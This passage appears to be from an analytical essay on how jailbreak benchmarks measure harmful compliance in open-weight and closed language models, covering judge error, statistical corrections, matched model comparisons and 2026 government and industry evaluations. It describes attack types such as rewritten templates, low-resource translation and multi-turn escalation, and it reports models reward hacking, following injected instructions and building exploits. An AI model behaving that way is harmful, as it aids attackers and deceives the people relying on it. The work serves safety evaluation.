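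Accuracy depends on the judge. Let p be the true harmful compliance rate, se the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful replies it labels harmful) and fp its false-positive rate (the share of harmless replies it labels harmful). The rate a tester should expect to observe is

observed = se × p + fp × (1 − p).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply with half of all requests and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. The observed compliance rates are 0.60 and 0.46, which means the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 for one model, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the other. The judge's errors cause the entire 14-point gap, and its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this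 mistake with other models.

### Agreement with a human reader

Pal tested models from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and one person re-checked about 80 replies from each. Pal measured agreement between this person and the judge with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pal also counted incoherent replies, which neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. The last column shows the judge's successes minus the incoherent replies.

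| Model | Agreement (κ) | Template attacks | Incoherent replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.71 | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.76 | 65.6% | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 | 65.2% | 21.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 53.8% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.85 | 25.4% | 9.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.84 | 41.0% | 5.8% | 35.2% |
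| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 17.4% | 2.1% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.90 | 12.0% | 0.8% | 11.2% |

Agreement between the judge and the person fell as attack success rose (r = −0.96 across these ten models and two closed Gemini models). If the re-checked replies were a typical mix, the two disagreed on about 11 of 80 replies from the smallest Qwen model and about one of 80 from the largest. Most of the large model's replies were presumably plain refusals, which are easy to label.

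κ doesn't show which way the judge erred. Pal therefore tried the harshest reading, in which the judge had wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success. That is the calculation in the last column. Small models other than Phi still average about 40%, against about 16% for the large ones, so the broad difference survives.

The differences among the small models mostly disappear. In the two comparisons where Pal ran both models the same way, the gap between Qwen2.5 at 0.5B and 7B shrinks from 19.6 points to 0.8, and the gap between Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B shrinks from 11.8 to 4.5. The harsh reading is also hard to dismiss, because it would produce a κ of about 0.66 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B, close to the reported 0.71 and 0.83. But missed harmful replies could produce similar values, so this check can't show how much size matters below 7B.

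### Correcting a rate for judge error

Solving the equation above for the true rate gives

p = (observed − fp) / (se − fp),

which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Pal did not measure the judge's error rates on these replies and assumed a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. JailbreakBench, the benchmark on which Pal modelled the judge, found a much higher false-positive rate of about 0.12 on its own validation data. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the lower value gives (0.708 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.784. The table compares the two assumptions.

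| Assumed false-positive rate | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.8% | 12.6% | 58.2 |
| 0.01 | 78.4% | 13.0% | 65.4 |
| 0.12 | 75.4% | 0.8% | 74.6 |

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, correcting for them widens the gap, because the formula divides the observed gap by se − fp, which is less than 1. The corrected rate for the large model is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate, and at 0.12 almost all its apparent successes are false positives. A false-positive rate of 0.12 can't apply to direct requests, because the judge labelled only 1.8% of the large model's replies to those as harmful, and the formula would give a negative compliance rate.

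Correcting for judge error shrinks the gap when the judge makes more false positives on the small model. For both Qwen models to have a true harmful-reply rate of 13.0%, the judge would have to label about 68% of the small model's harmless replies as harmful. That would put κ at about 0.3, so the human check makes it very unlikely that judge error explains the whole difference.

### Comparing increases in log-odds

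Pal compared log-odds because, in percentage points, the templates looked far more damaging to Qwen2.5-0.5B than to Qwen2.5-72B. Ratios reverse the order, since the small model's rate grew 6-fold and the large model's 7-fold, but they are no fairer. A rate can't exceed 100%, so the small model's rate could have grown at most 8.5-fold from its starting value of 11.8%, while the large model's could have grown more than 50-fold from 1.8%.

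Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. A compliance rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 90% has +2.2. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds of compliance by the same factor, whatever the model's starting rate.

Log-odds are more sensitive to scoring errors when a rate is close to zero. Qwen2.5-72B complied with about 7 of 400 direct requests. A false-positive rate of 1% would account for about half of those, and correcting for it changes the model's increase in log-odds from 2.06 to 2.80, while the small model's increase changes only from 2.90 to 3.27. Because of changes like these, the correction reduces the average difference between small and large models from 0.33 to 0.03.

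### Empty and off-topic replies

Some testers count an empty reply as safe. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* tested each of ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 94 prompt-injection attempts, which try to override a model's existing instructions. Six models had a vulnerability rate of zero, but two of those six, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, often gave empty replies.

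The paper attributes the empty replies to safety mechanisms that act before the model starts writing. That seems doubtful for open-weight models, which normally have no separate filter unless the person running them adds one. A formatting mistake or a limit on prompt length could also produce empty replies. Most attacks on Mistral 7B succeeded in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, so a rate of zero is weak evidence that the model is safe.

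The same study also tried 73 jailbreak prompts on six models, and many attempts timed out. It divides the number of harmful replies by all 73 prompts, so timeouts count as safe replies. The last column divides by completed replies instead.

| Model | Timeouts | Harmful replies | Share of all prompts | Share of completed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 49 | 67.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 36 | 49.3% | 69.2% |
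| Qwen3 1.7B | 18 | 8 | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31 | 7 | 9.6% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 18 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Llama 3.2 1B looks slightly safer than Qwen3 1.7B by one measure and slightly less safe by the other. Neither denominator is ideal, because the prompts that time out may be the longest and most effective ones. The sixth model, Qwen3 4B, completed no replies, so its count of zero harmful replies is not evidence about its safety.

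Off-topic replies cause a similar problem. In one example, Wang and colleagues split the words of a prompt into unusual pieces as a defence. MobiLlama-1B misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave an irrelevant, harmless answer. A judge has to label such a reply safe, although the model never refused.

Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, can raise the measured success rate by counting off-topic replies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate the harmful request into a language with little training data. Of the 50 replies they reviewed from Vicuna-7B, an early chat model built on Llama, 31 just translated the request back into English. Keyword matching gave these attacks a 96.0% success rate across three models, while a Qwen3 judge that checked whether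 the reply answered the request gave 2.7%.

### Harmful replies of little use

Small models sometimes comply with harmful requests in ways that would hardly help anyone. Wang and colleagues measured how often phrases were repeated within replies their judge had labelled harmful. Most of the less safe families had repetition rates above 0.4, and Dolly reached 0.8, while Qwen3 at 14B and StableLM 2 at 12B were below 0.05. When asked how to injure someone, one TinyLlama model repeated a few generic phrases and gave no real instructions.

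Automatic measures of fluency can miss repetition. Wang and colleagues found that Dolly's replies scored well for coherence and predictability because they were repetitive.

Whether such replies should count depends on what the tester wants to know. HarmBench counts an attempt to comply even if it fails. StrongREJECT, another scoring method, also takes quality into account. Its judge rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and sets r to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The score is

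z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8.

Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a successful attack. A vague reply with s = 1 and c = 3 scores 0.25, so it counts as a failed attack even though the model did not refuse.

Quality scoring gives a better estimate of the harm a model could do, but tends to make small models look safer. Counting attempts is a fairer measure of how well a developer taught its models to refuse. A comparison of developers should probably use attempts and report quality separately.

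### Recent audits of judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three models of similar size, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The table shows their results averaged over the eight attacks.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

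The three judges rank the models in the same order overall, although their rates differ widely. This gives mild support to family rankings, but the order can change for a single attack. When the attack reworded requests, keyword matching gave Qwen3 a rate of 100% and Vicuna 98%, while the Qwen3-30B judge gave them 4% and 64%. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the judges with human labels, so their results don't show which judge is right.

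Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, did collect human labels. They attacked four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and kept only the replies that a StrongREJECT judge had labelled harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, which means that only 22% of the judge's positives were correct. (The paper attaches the percentages the wrong way round, but it also says that fewer replies received each higher harm score, which supports the counts.)

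On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges averaged only slightly above the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The smaller models' replies were slightly harder to judge. Taking a vote among the judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

These figures probably overstate how badly judges do in ordinary tests. The sample included only replies that one judge had already labeled harmful, so it left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite 93% agreement with people for the HarmBench judge, one of the four. Some attacks also made thousands of attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to produce a false positive.

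A small difference in false-positive rates grows quickly with repeated attempts. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of a large model's harmless replies and 3% of a small model's, and its errors are independent. Over 25 attempts at a request, it will wrongly flag at least one reply about 22% of the time for the large model and 53% for the small one, so the models would appear 31 points apart even if neither ever complied.

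Switching judges could also change how safety appears to vary with model size. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) compared Meta's Llama Guard 3 judges at 1B and 8B on targets from 1B to 70B. The larger judge gave lower attack success rates, and the difference grew with the size of the target, reaching 20 points at 70B. They had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate, and their evaluation set had only ten prompts, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

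A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, attack success fell by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when they made the judge's output deterministic. A deterministic judge is consistent, but it can still repeat the same mistake.

A tester can avoid assuming any error rates by having people check a sample of each model's replies. If a is the share of the judge's harmful verdicts that people confirm, and b the share of its safe verdicts that people overturn, then

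p = observed × a + (1 − observed) × b.

Schwinn and colleagues estimated the first judge's false positives but not how often it missed harmful replies, so they could correct only for the false positives. The missed replies matter more for a large model with a harmful-reply rate near zero. If the judge labels 1.8% of replies harmful and misses harm in just 1% of the replies it calls safe, the misses add about one percentage point to the true rate.

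### Differences in how testers run the models

Testers also tend to run small and large models differently, and the effects on the models' outputs could change the scores even if the judge made no errors. Small models fit on one graphics card, so testers usually run them locally, often quantised (stored with fewer bits per parameter). Large models usually run on a hosting company's servers with that company's settings.

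Quantisation probably does not explain the small models' high rates. Wang and colleagues tested three versions of it on Qwen2.5 models, and attack success fell slightly, by 15.9% with the best version. Pal used a different kind of four-bit quantisation, so the result may not carry over exactly.

Sampling settings, such as temperature (how randomly a model picks its next word), matter mainly when testers collect many replies to each request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models at 49 combinations of sampling settings and collected 49 replies per request at each combination. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose steadily with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success. If each reply independently has a chance q of being harmful,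 the chance of at least one harmful reply in K replies is 1 − (1 − q)^K, so 1% per reply becomes about 39% over 49 replies.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at a temperature of 0.8. Llama 2 7B complied with none of 50 plain requests when they sampled one reply to each. With 100 replies per request, the Qwen3 judge labeled at least one reply harmful for half of the requests. Pal sampled one reply per prompt, so differences in temperature between small and large models probably explain little of the size gap.

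System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, can also differ. Hosting companies may add their own, and some models' chat formats include a default. Even giving every model the same safety reminder can widen the gap between families that already differ in robustness. When Wang and colleagues added one to both the system prompt and the user's message, attack success fell to between 54% and 86% of its original value in the more robust families, barely changed in the weaker ones, and rose slightly for MobileLLaMA.

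Pal says the decisive check on hosting would be to run one model both locally and through a hosting company, but did not do this. A separate test of whether the sender's location matters approximates this check. It sent template attacks through five cities to hosted copies of two of the small models and found no detectable effect of location. Averaged over the cities, attacks succeeded 47.6% of the time against hosted Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 51.2% against the local version. For Phi-3.5-mini, the rates were 30.4% hosted and 25.4% local. The location test used only one of the two template collections, but this seems to have mattered little, since DeepSeek-V3, hosted in both tests, had attack success rates of 11.8% and 12.0%. The hosted and local rates differed by five points or less for these two small models, while the drop from Qwen2.5-7B to 72B was 39 points.

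## Comparing models of the same size and date

If size, release date and the way testers run a model all change the harmful compliance rate, one remedy is a matched comparison between models from different families that have about the same parameter count, came out at about the same time and ran under the same conditions. A gap between two such models can still come from chance or from the choice of test, but it is better evidence of a family effect than a gap between a 1B Gemma and a 70B Llama. Few testers design their studies this way, so most matched pairs have to come from studies done for other purposes.

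### Rules for a matched set

The tolerance for matching models by size works better as a ratio than as a difference in parameter count. A gap of two billion parameters is likely to affect behavior between a 1B and a 3B model, but not between a 70B and a 72B model.

The size ratio to allow between compared models depends on how quickly compliance changes with size. In Pal's test, the log-odds of complying with a template attack fell by 1.98 between Qwen2.5 at 7B and at 72B, while the natural logarithm of the parameter count rose by 2.33, a slope of about 0.85 in magnitude. If this slope held elsewhere, two models whose sizes differ by a factor r would differ in log-odds by about 0.85 × ln r from size alone. For r = 1.5 the difference is 0.35, which is 8 or 9 percentage points when the compliance rate is near 50% and about 4 when it is near 15%. Llama's slope between 1B and 3B was about half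 as steep. A factor of 1.5 is therefore a fairly loose tolerance, and a gap of a few points between models that far apart in size is not evidence of a family effect.

It seems reasonable to compare models released within about six months of each other. Qwen's generations came out three to seven months apart in 2024 and 2025, so a much wider window would often pair a model with the successor to the one it competed against. The models should also all have been released before the attacks in the test were published, or all after. JailbreakV-28K, one of the two template collections Pal used, appeared in 2024. Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, so it could not have trained the model on that collection, while developers of later models could have.

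Testers have to decide which parameters to count in mixture-of-experts models. Mixtral's 47 billion total parameters put it just within a factor of 1.5 of Llama-3.1-70B, but its 13 billion active parameters are less than a fifth of Llama's 70 billion. A strict tester can require a pair to qualify on both total and active parameters, which in practice mostly limits mixture-of-experts models to comparisons with each other.

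Reasoning should also be either on for both models or off for both. R1 has no switch to turn reasoning off, so it can only be paired with other models that always reason.

Serving means how the tester runs the model, including numerical precision, the rule for choosing the next token, the system prompt and the maximum reply length. Pal recommends one decoding rule for every model and a fixed hosting company for hosted ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), followed a stricter procedure in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the open-weight models and ran them on its own cloud servers with the developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2, it also reproduced two of the developer's published benchmark results to check its setup. CAISI warns that tests through a company's own service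 may give different results, especially for safety.

If a developer released several post-trained versions of a model, the result can depend on which one the tester uses, even for a pair that passes all these rules. Google's first 2B Gemma and the 2.4B MiniCPM both came out in February 2024, so they match on size and date. In the small-model study by Wang and colleagues, Gemma's average attack success rate was 9 points lower than that of the MiniCPM trained without direct preference optimisation and 28 points lower than that of the version trained with it. The fairest choice is probably the version the developer recommends to ordinary users, but a tester who has both should report both.

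It is best to choose the matching rules before seeing any results. Stretching the date window by a month or counting active instead of total parameters can add or remove a pair, and researchers may be tempted to keep whichever pairs support the ranking they expect.

### How few pairs qualify

Pal's ten open-weight models form 39 pairs in which the two models come from different developers. Only four of those pairs have a size ratio of 1.5 or less. Excluding Mixtral with Llama-3.1-70B, which came out seven months apart, leaves three. These include no Mistral or DeepSeek models, and each includes a Llama model, so none directly compares Qwen, Gemma and Phi with one another.

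Cisco's table of eight models is less useful for this comparison because none of its 28 pairs is close enough in both total parameters and release date. Phi-4 is close enough in size to GPT-OSS-20b, and Mistral Large-2 to GLM-4.5-Air, but the first pair came out eight months apart and the second twelve.

Matching models by active instead of total parameters adds one pair to Cisco's set, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek v3.1. DeepSeek v3.1 has about 37 billion active parameters and came out four months after Qwen3-32B. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 6.5 percentage points less often against DeepSeek (95% interval about 2 to 11, if Cisco held roughly 500 conversations with each model). Single-turn attacks succeeded 5.4 points more often against DeepSeek (95% interval about 2 to 8). Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, but they favour different developers. The pair is also a doubtful match, because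 DeepSeek has about 21 times as many total parameters and Cisco did not report whether reasoning was on.

Having so few pairs weakens the conclusions. Each pair compares two families at only one size, and either family may be better or worse at other sizes. Some of the gap may also come from chance differences in training, since identically trained 1B models differ in how easily they break. Testing more prompts would reduce sampling error but would solve neither problem. Pairs also exist only where two developers released models of the same size, which leaves out developers who publish only very large models.

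### Three pairs from one template test

Pal does not list release dates. Google released the 2B Gemma 2 and Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini followed in August, and Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 came out in September. So the two models in each pair were released no more than about two months apart.

For two compliance rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

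(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

The table gives the first model's rate minus the second's in percentage points, with the interval in brackets; n is 400. The last column makes the harsh assumption that the judge wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success.

| Pair | Direct requests | Template attacks | Template attacks, incoherent replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B minus Qwen2.5-72B | 1.6 (−0.6 to 3.8) | 4.8 (−0.1 to 9.7) | 4.1 (−0.6 to 8.8) |
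| Llama-3.2-3B minus Phi-3.5-mini | 5.8 (2.1 to 9.5) | 28.4 (21.9 to 34.9) | 20.2 (14.3 to 26.1) |
| Gemma-2-2B minus Llama-3.2-3B | 6.2 (1.5 to 10.9) | 11.4 (4.6 to 18.2) | 7.2 (0.4 to 14.0) |

The 70B pair is the closest match in size, with a ratio of 1.03, and has the smallest gap. Its interval for template attacks only just includes zero, and little should hang on that. Pal's rates are averages of rounded percentages and can be off by up to half a point. The interval also treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, although both models answered the same prompts. If r is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts, the quantity under the square root becomes

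[ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2r√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ) ] / n.

Prompts that get past one model probably tend to get past the other, which would make r positive. The paper does not report r, but a correlation of only about 0.06 would raise the lower end of the interval above zero. A tester who treated the prompts as unrelated would need about 860 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.8 points.

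Even a statistically significant gap of that size would be hard to attribute to the developers. Pal reached both 70B models through a gateway that picks a hosting company for each request, and each company uses its own settings. For Phi-3.5-mini, the hosted and local results differed by 5 points. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B therefore appear to resist these templates about equally well.

Models with the same overall attack success rate can still be vulnerable in different categories of harm. In ten of the twelve models Pal tested, template attacks succeeded more often on cybercrime and fraud than on misinformation and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two exceptions. Across the five categories of harm, the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of only 0.33. Five categories are too few for a reliable correlation,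 but the result suggests that a benchmark weighted towards cybercrime could rank these two models differently from one weighted towards weapons.

The gap between Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini is much harder to dismiss. Phi is 1.27 times the size of Llama, which might account for 3 to 5 of the 28.4 points. Even if the judge wrongly counted all of Llama's incoherent replies as successes and none of Phi's, correcting the error would leave a gap of 11 points. However, random sampling was used to generate Llama's replies but not Phi's.

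To look for an explanation inside the models, Pal recorded their internal activations on 120 pairs of refusals and compliant replies and measured how far apart the two groups lay, in standard deviations. For Phi-3.5-mini, the distance was 6.78 on plain requests and 3.97 on requests inside templates. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, so the templates nearly erased the difference between refusing and complying. This fits the idea that Phi's refusals are more robust, but Qwen2.5-0.5B is almost eight times smaller, so size could explain the contrast as well as Microsoft's training could. Pal names Llama-3.2-3B as the obvious next model to compare with Phi.

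The remaining pair, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, is at the limit of the size tolerance. The size difference alone could account for 4 to 9 points of the 11.4-point gap. Removing incoherent replies reduces the gap to 7.2 points, so this pair offers little evidence that Meta's training was better than Google's.

### The same small models under other attacks

Wang and colleagues tested the same three small models. They had every model generate the most likely next token at each step, so their comparison controls for decoding better than Pal's. The table shows success rates for some of their twelve methods.

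| Kind of attack | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 11.4% | 27.1% | 20.0% |
| Fixed human-written templates | 37.7% | 16.9% | 28.0% |
| Automatically rewritten templates | 85.7% | 10.0% | 27.1% |
| Requests rewritten by an attacker model | 54.3% | 72.9% | 62.9% |
| Optimised string | 45.7% | 60.0% | 45.7% |
| Gradual escalation over several messages | 42.9% | 48.6% | 41.4% |
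| Average of all twelve methods | 38.4% | 39.3% | 36.1% |

On average, the models are within about 3 points of each other. Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, which were 28.4 points apart under Pal's templates, are 3.2 points apart here. But there are large gaps in both directions on individual attack methods. Rewritten templates had a success rate 76 points higher against Gemma than against Llama, while direct requests had a success rate 16 points higher against Llama. A tester who used only one of these methods could have put either model well ahead, depending on the method.

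The two studies got opposite results even with fixed human-written templates. Wang and colleagues found Llama safer than Phi by 11 points, with an interval of about −3 to 25 if the 70 questions are treated as the sample, while Pal found Phi safer by 28 points. Sampling error can't explain the difference. Phi's rates are nearly the same in both studies, so almost all of the difference comes from Llama, and nobody has tested whether the templates, the decoding rule or Pal's compression to four bits caused it.

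The study by Wang and colleagues also includes a closely matched pair from 2025. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, came out in late February, and Qwen3-4B came out in April. The average attack success rate was 27.5% for Phi and 40.5% for Qwen. Rewritten templates succeeded 4.3% of the time against Phi and 48.6% against Qwen. Gradual escalation was more effective against Phi, succeeding 54.3% of the time compared with 38.6% against Qwen.

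This pair breaks the rule about reasoning, because Qwen3 reasons by default and Phi-4-mini can't. Wang and colleagues used each model's default format and stopped replies at 512 tokens. If reasoning was on, Qwen3 may often have hit that limit before answering, and the judge would then have scored an unfinished chain of thought. Part of the 13 points could therefore come from the reasoning mode and the length limit.

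### Chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters

The Peking University study by Wang, Yang and colleagues provides the cleanest matched set, though it was about protective prompts. It includes three non-reasoning chat models with 7 billion parameters, released between July and November 2023. They all received the same requests in the same disguises, and one judge labelled the replies. The study also includes two later Qwen models of nearly the same size. The table shows the share of safe replies without any protective prompt.

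| Model | Release | AdvBench, direct | AdvBench, disguised | HarmBench, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | July 2023 | 99.8% | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | August 2023 | 100.0% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | November 2023 | 54.8% | 21.7% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | September 2024 | 94.8% | 35.4% | not reported |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | April 2025 | 99.0% | 75.6% | 64.3% |

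Among the 2023 models, Llama leads Qwen by 7.5 points on disguised requests. Each model's 3,120 replies to these are based on 520 different requests, so they are not all independent. Treating only the requests as independent gives an interval of about 3 to 12 points for the lead. On HarmBench, Llama leads by 12.9 points.

DeepSeek is 57 points behind Qwen and 65 behind Llama on the same disguised requests. Size, date and reasoning can't explain gaps that large, so this is the strongest sign of a family effect among the matched pairs. DeepSeek's model also gave unsafe replies to 45% of direct requests, which suggests the company had done little refusal training by then. The result doesn't carry over to DeepSeek's later models. A year later, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest template success rate of any open-weight model in Pal's test.

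The first Qwen, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 replied safely to 79.0%, 35.4% and 75.6% of the same disguised requests. The 43.6-point drop from the first Qwen to Qwen2.5 is nearly six times the gap between Llama and Qwen in 2023 and about three-quarters of the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek. Pairing Llama 2 with Qwen2.5 would put Meta ahead by 51 points, while pairing it with Qwen3 would put Meta ahead by 11. A date window excludes both pairs. But Qwen's safe-reply rate varies too much between generations for a single figure to represent the safety of Alibaba's 7B to 8B models, so a family effect measured in one year may not hold in the next.

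Even the 2023 gap between the matched Llama and Qwen models depends on the system prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested two protective prompts. With the first, which told the model that it was a safe assistant, Llama's lead nearly disappeared, with safe replies 95.5% of the time against 94.6% for Qwen. With the second, which described safe replies as the model's task, Qwen led with 96.5% against 92.7% for Llama. Adding three harmless example exchanges to the second prompt lowered Qwen to 75.3% and Llama to 83.0%, which put Llama ahead again.

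The study gives results by disguise for only one model, Huawei's Pangu, whose safe-reply rate ranged from 63.1% with the most effective disguise to 98.5% with the least effective. With only six disguises, replacing one or two could also change the order of models that are 7 points apart.

A model can also get a high safe-reply rate by refusing almost anything that looks like a trick. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts for detecting needless refusals. With the same disguises added to these prompts, Llama 2 refused 83.4% of them, the 2023 Qwen 80.3% and Qwen3 only 42.8%. Qwen3's safe-reply rate on disguised AdvBench requests was only about 3 points lower than the 2023 Qwen's, so it may be the better model for ordinary users. Comparing only harmful compliance would miss the difference in refusals.

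### Flagship models of 2026

The largest open-weight models now come out within a few months of each other, so flagships are easy to match on release date but harder to match on size. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, Moonshot's Kimi K2 models about a trillion and DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 1.6 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders can't match them on size. Many of the best-known tests of these flagships also don't measure harmful compliance.

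Several US government evaluations of Chinese open-weight models measure capabilities. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it more capable than any Chinese model it had previously evaluated. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered similar areas and found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also assessed a newer Moonshot model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

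The one success shows that Kimi K3 did not always refuse to carry out the attack, but the nine failures don't show that it refused the other times, because a model that tries and fails gets the same score as one that declines. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had the companies' outside filters switched off on the closed models so that refusals would lower the scores less often. Results like these can't rank families by how well they refuse.

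The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, comes closer to measuring safety but mostly covers other kinds of failure. iAfrica, summarising reporting by TechCrunch, describes 17 benchmarks and gives figures for two. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The other is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

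The user makes no harmful request in either test, so neither rate measures compliance with harmful requests. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still follow instructions hidden in an email. The prompt-injection figures also count a model as compromised if any of 15 attacks works. If the attacks were independent, 94.3% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 17% per attempt. The tracker also covers chemical and biological misuse, and found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, but iAfrica gives no rates by model for this.

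Gray Swan's figures also show that a developer's name predicts little across measures. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon had the two best results on prompt injection, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward-hacking rate of 62.8%. The models and tests both differ, and Flash is probably much smaller than the other two, so the contrast can't be attributed to the model or the test alone.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

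CAISI tested the same model, GLM-5.2, and found that it refused most malicious cyber requests, which seems to contradict SaferAI's findings. The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them plainly and then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model, and GLM-5.2 complied with few of them either way. The jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in its replies. But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working software exploits step by step, without malicious framing, it refused none of them.

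GLM-5.2 therefore seems to react more to stated bad intent than to the dangerous work itself. The test had only ten tasks, so the model's true refusal rate could still be as high as about a quarter, but SaferAI's result makes that less likely. Both results measure compliance, but they are not interchangeable, because some people who ask for an exploit have a legitimate reason, and a developer may choose to help them.

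CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models doesn't isolate how well post-training taught the models themselves to refuse. In the safety tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran with their companies' filters on, including classifiers for particular subjects. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, as they would run on a private computer. The comparison does fairly represent what users of each product would encounter.

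An earlier CAISI evaluation came closer, because it included an American open-weight model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss). The announcement quotes the US Secretary of Commerce on the danger of relying on foreign AI, so the choice of reference models deserves some scrutiny.

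NIST does not give a separate figure for gpt-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of requests and the American ones with 5% to 12%. NIST's 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model is just below the DeepSeek range, so the two figures may come from different parts of the test. If the American range includes gpt-oss, it complied with at most 12% of requests. TechRepublic also says that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, which is possible only for the open-weight models.

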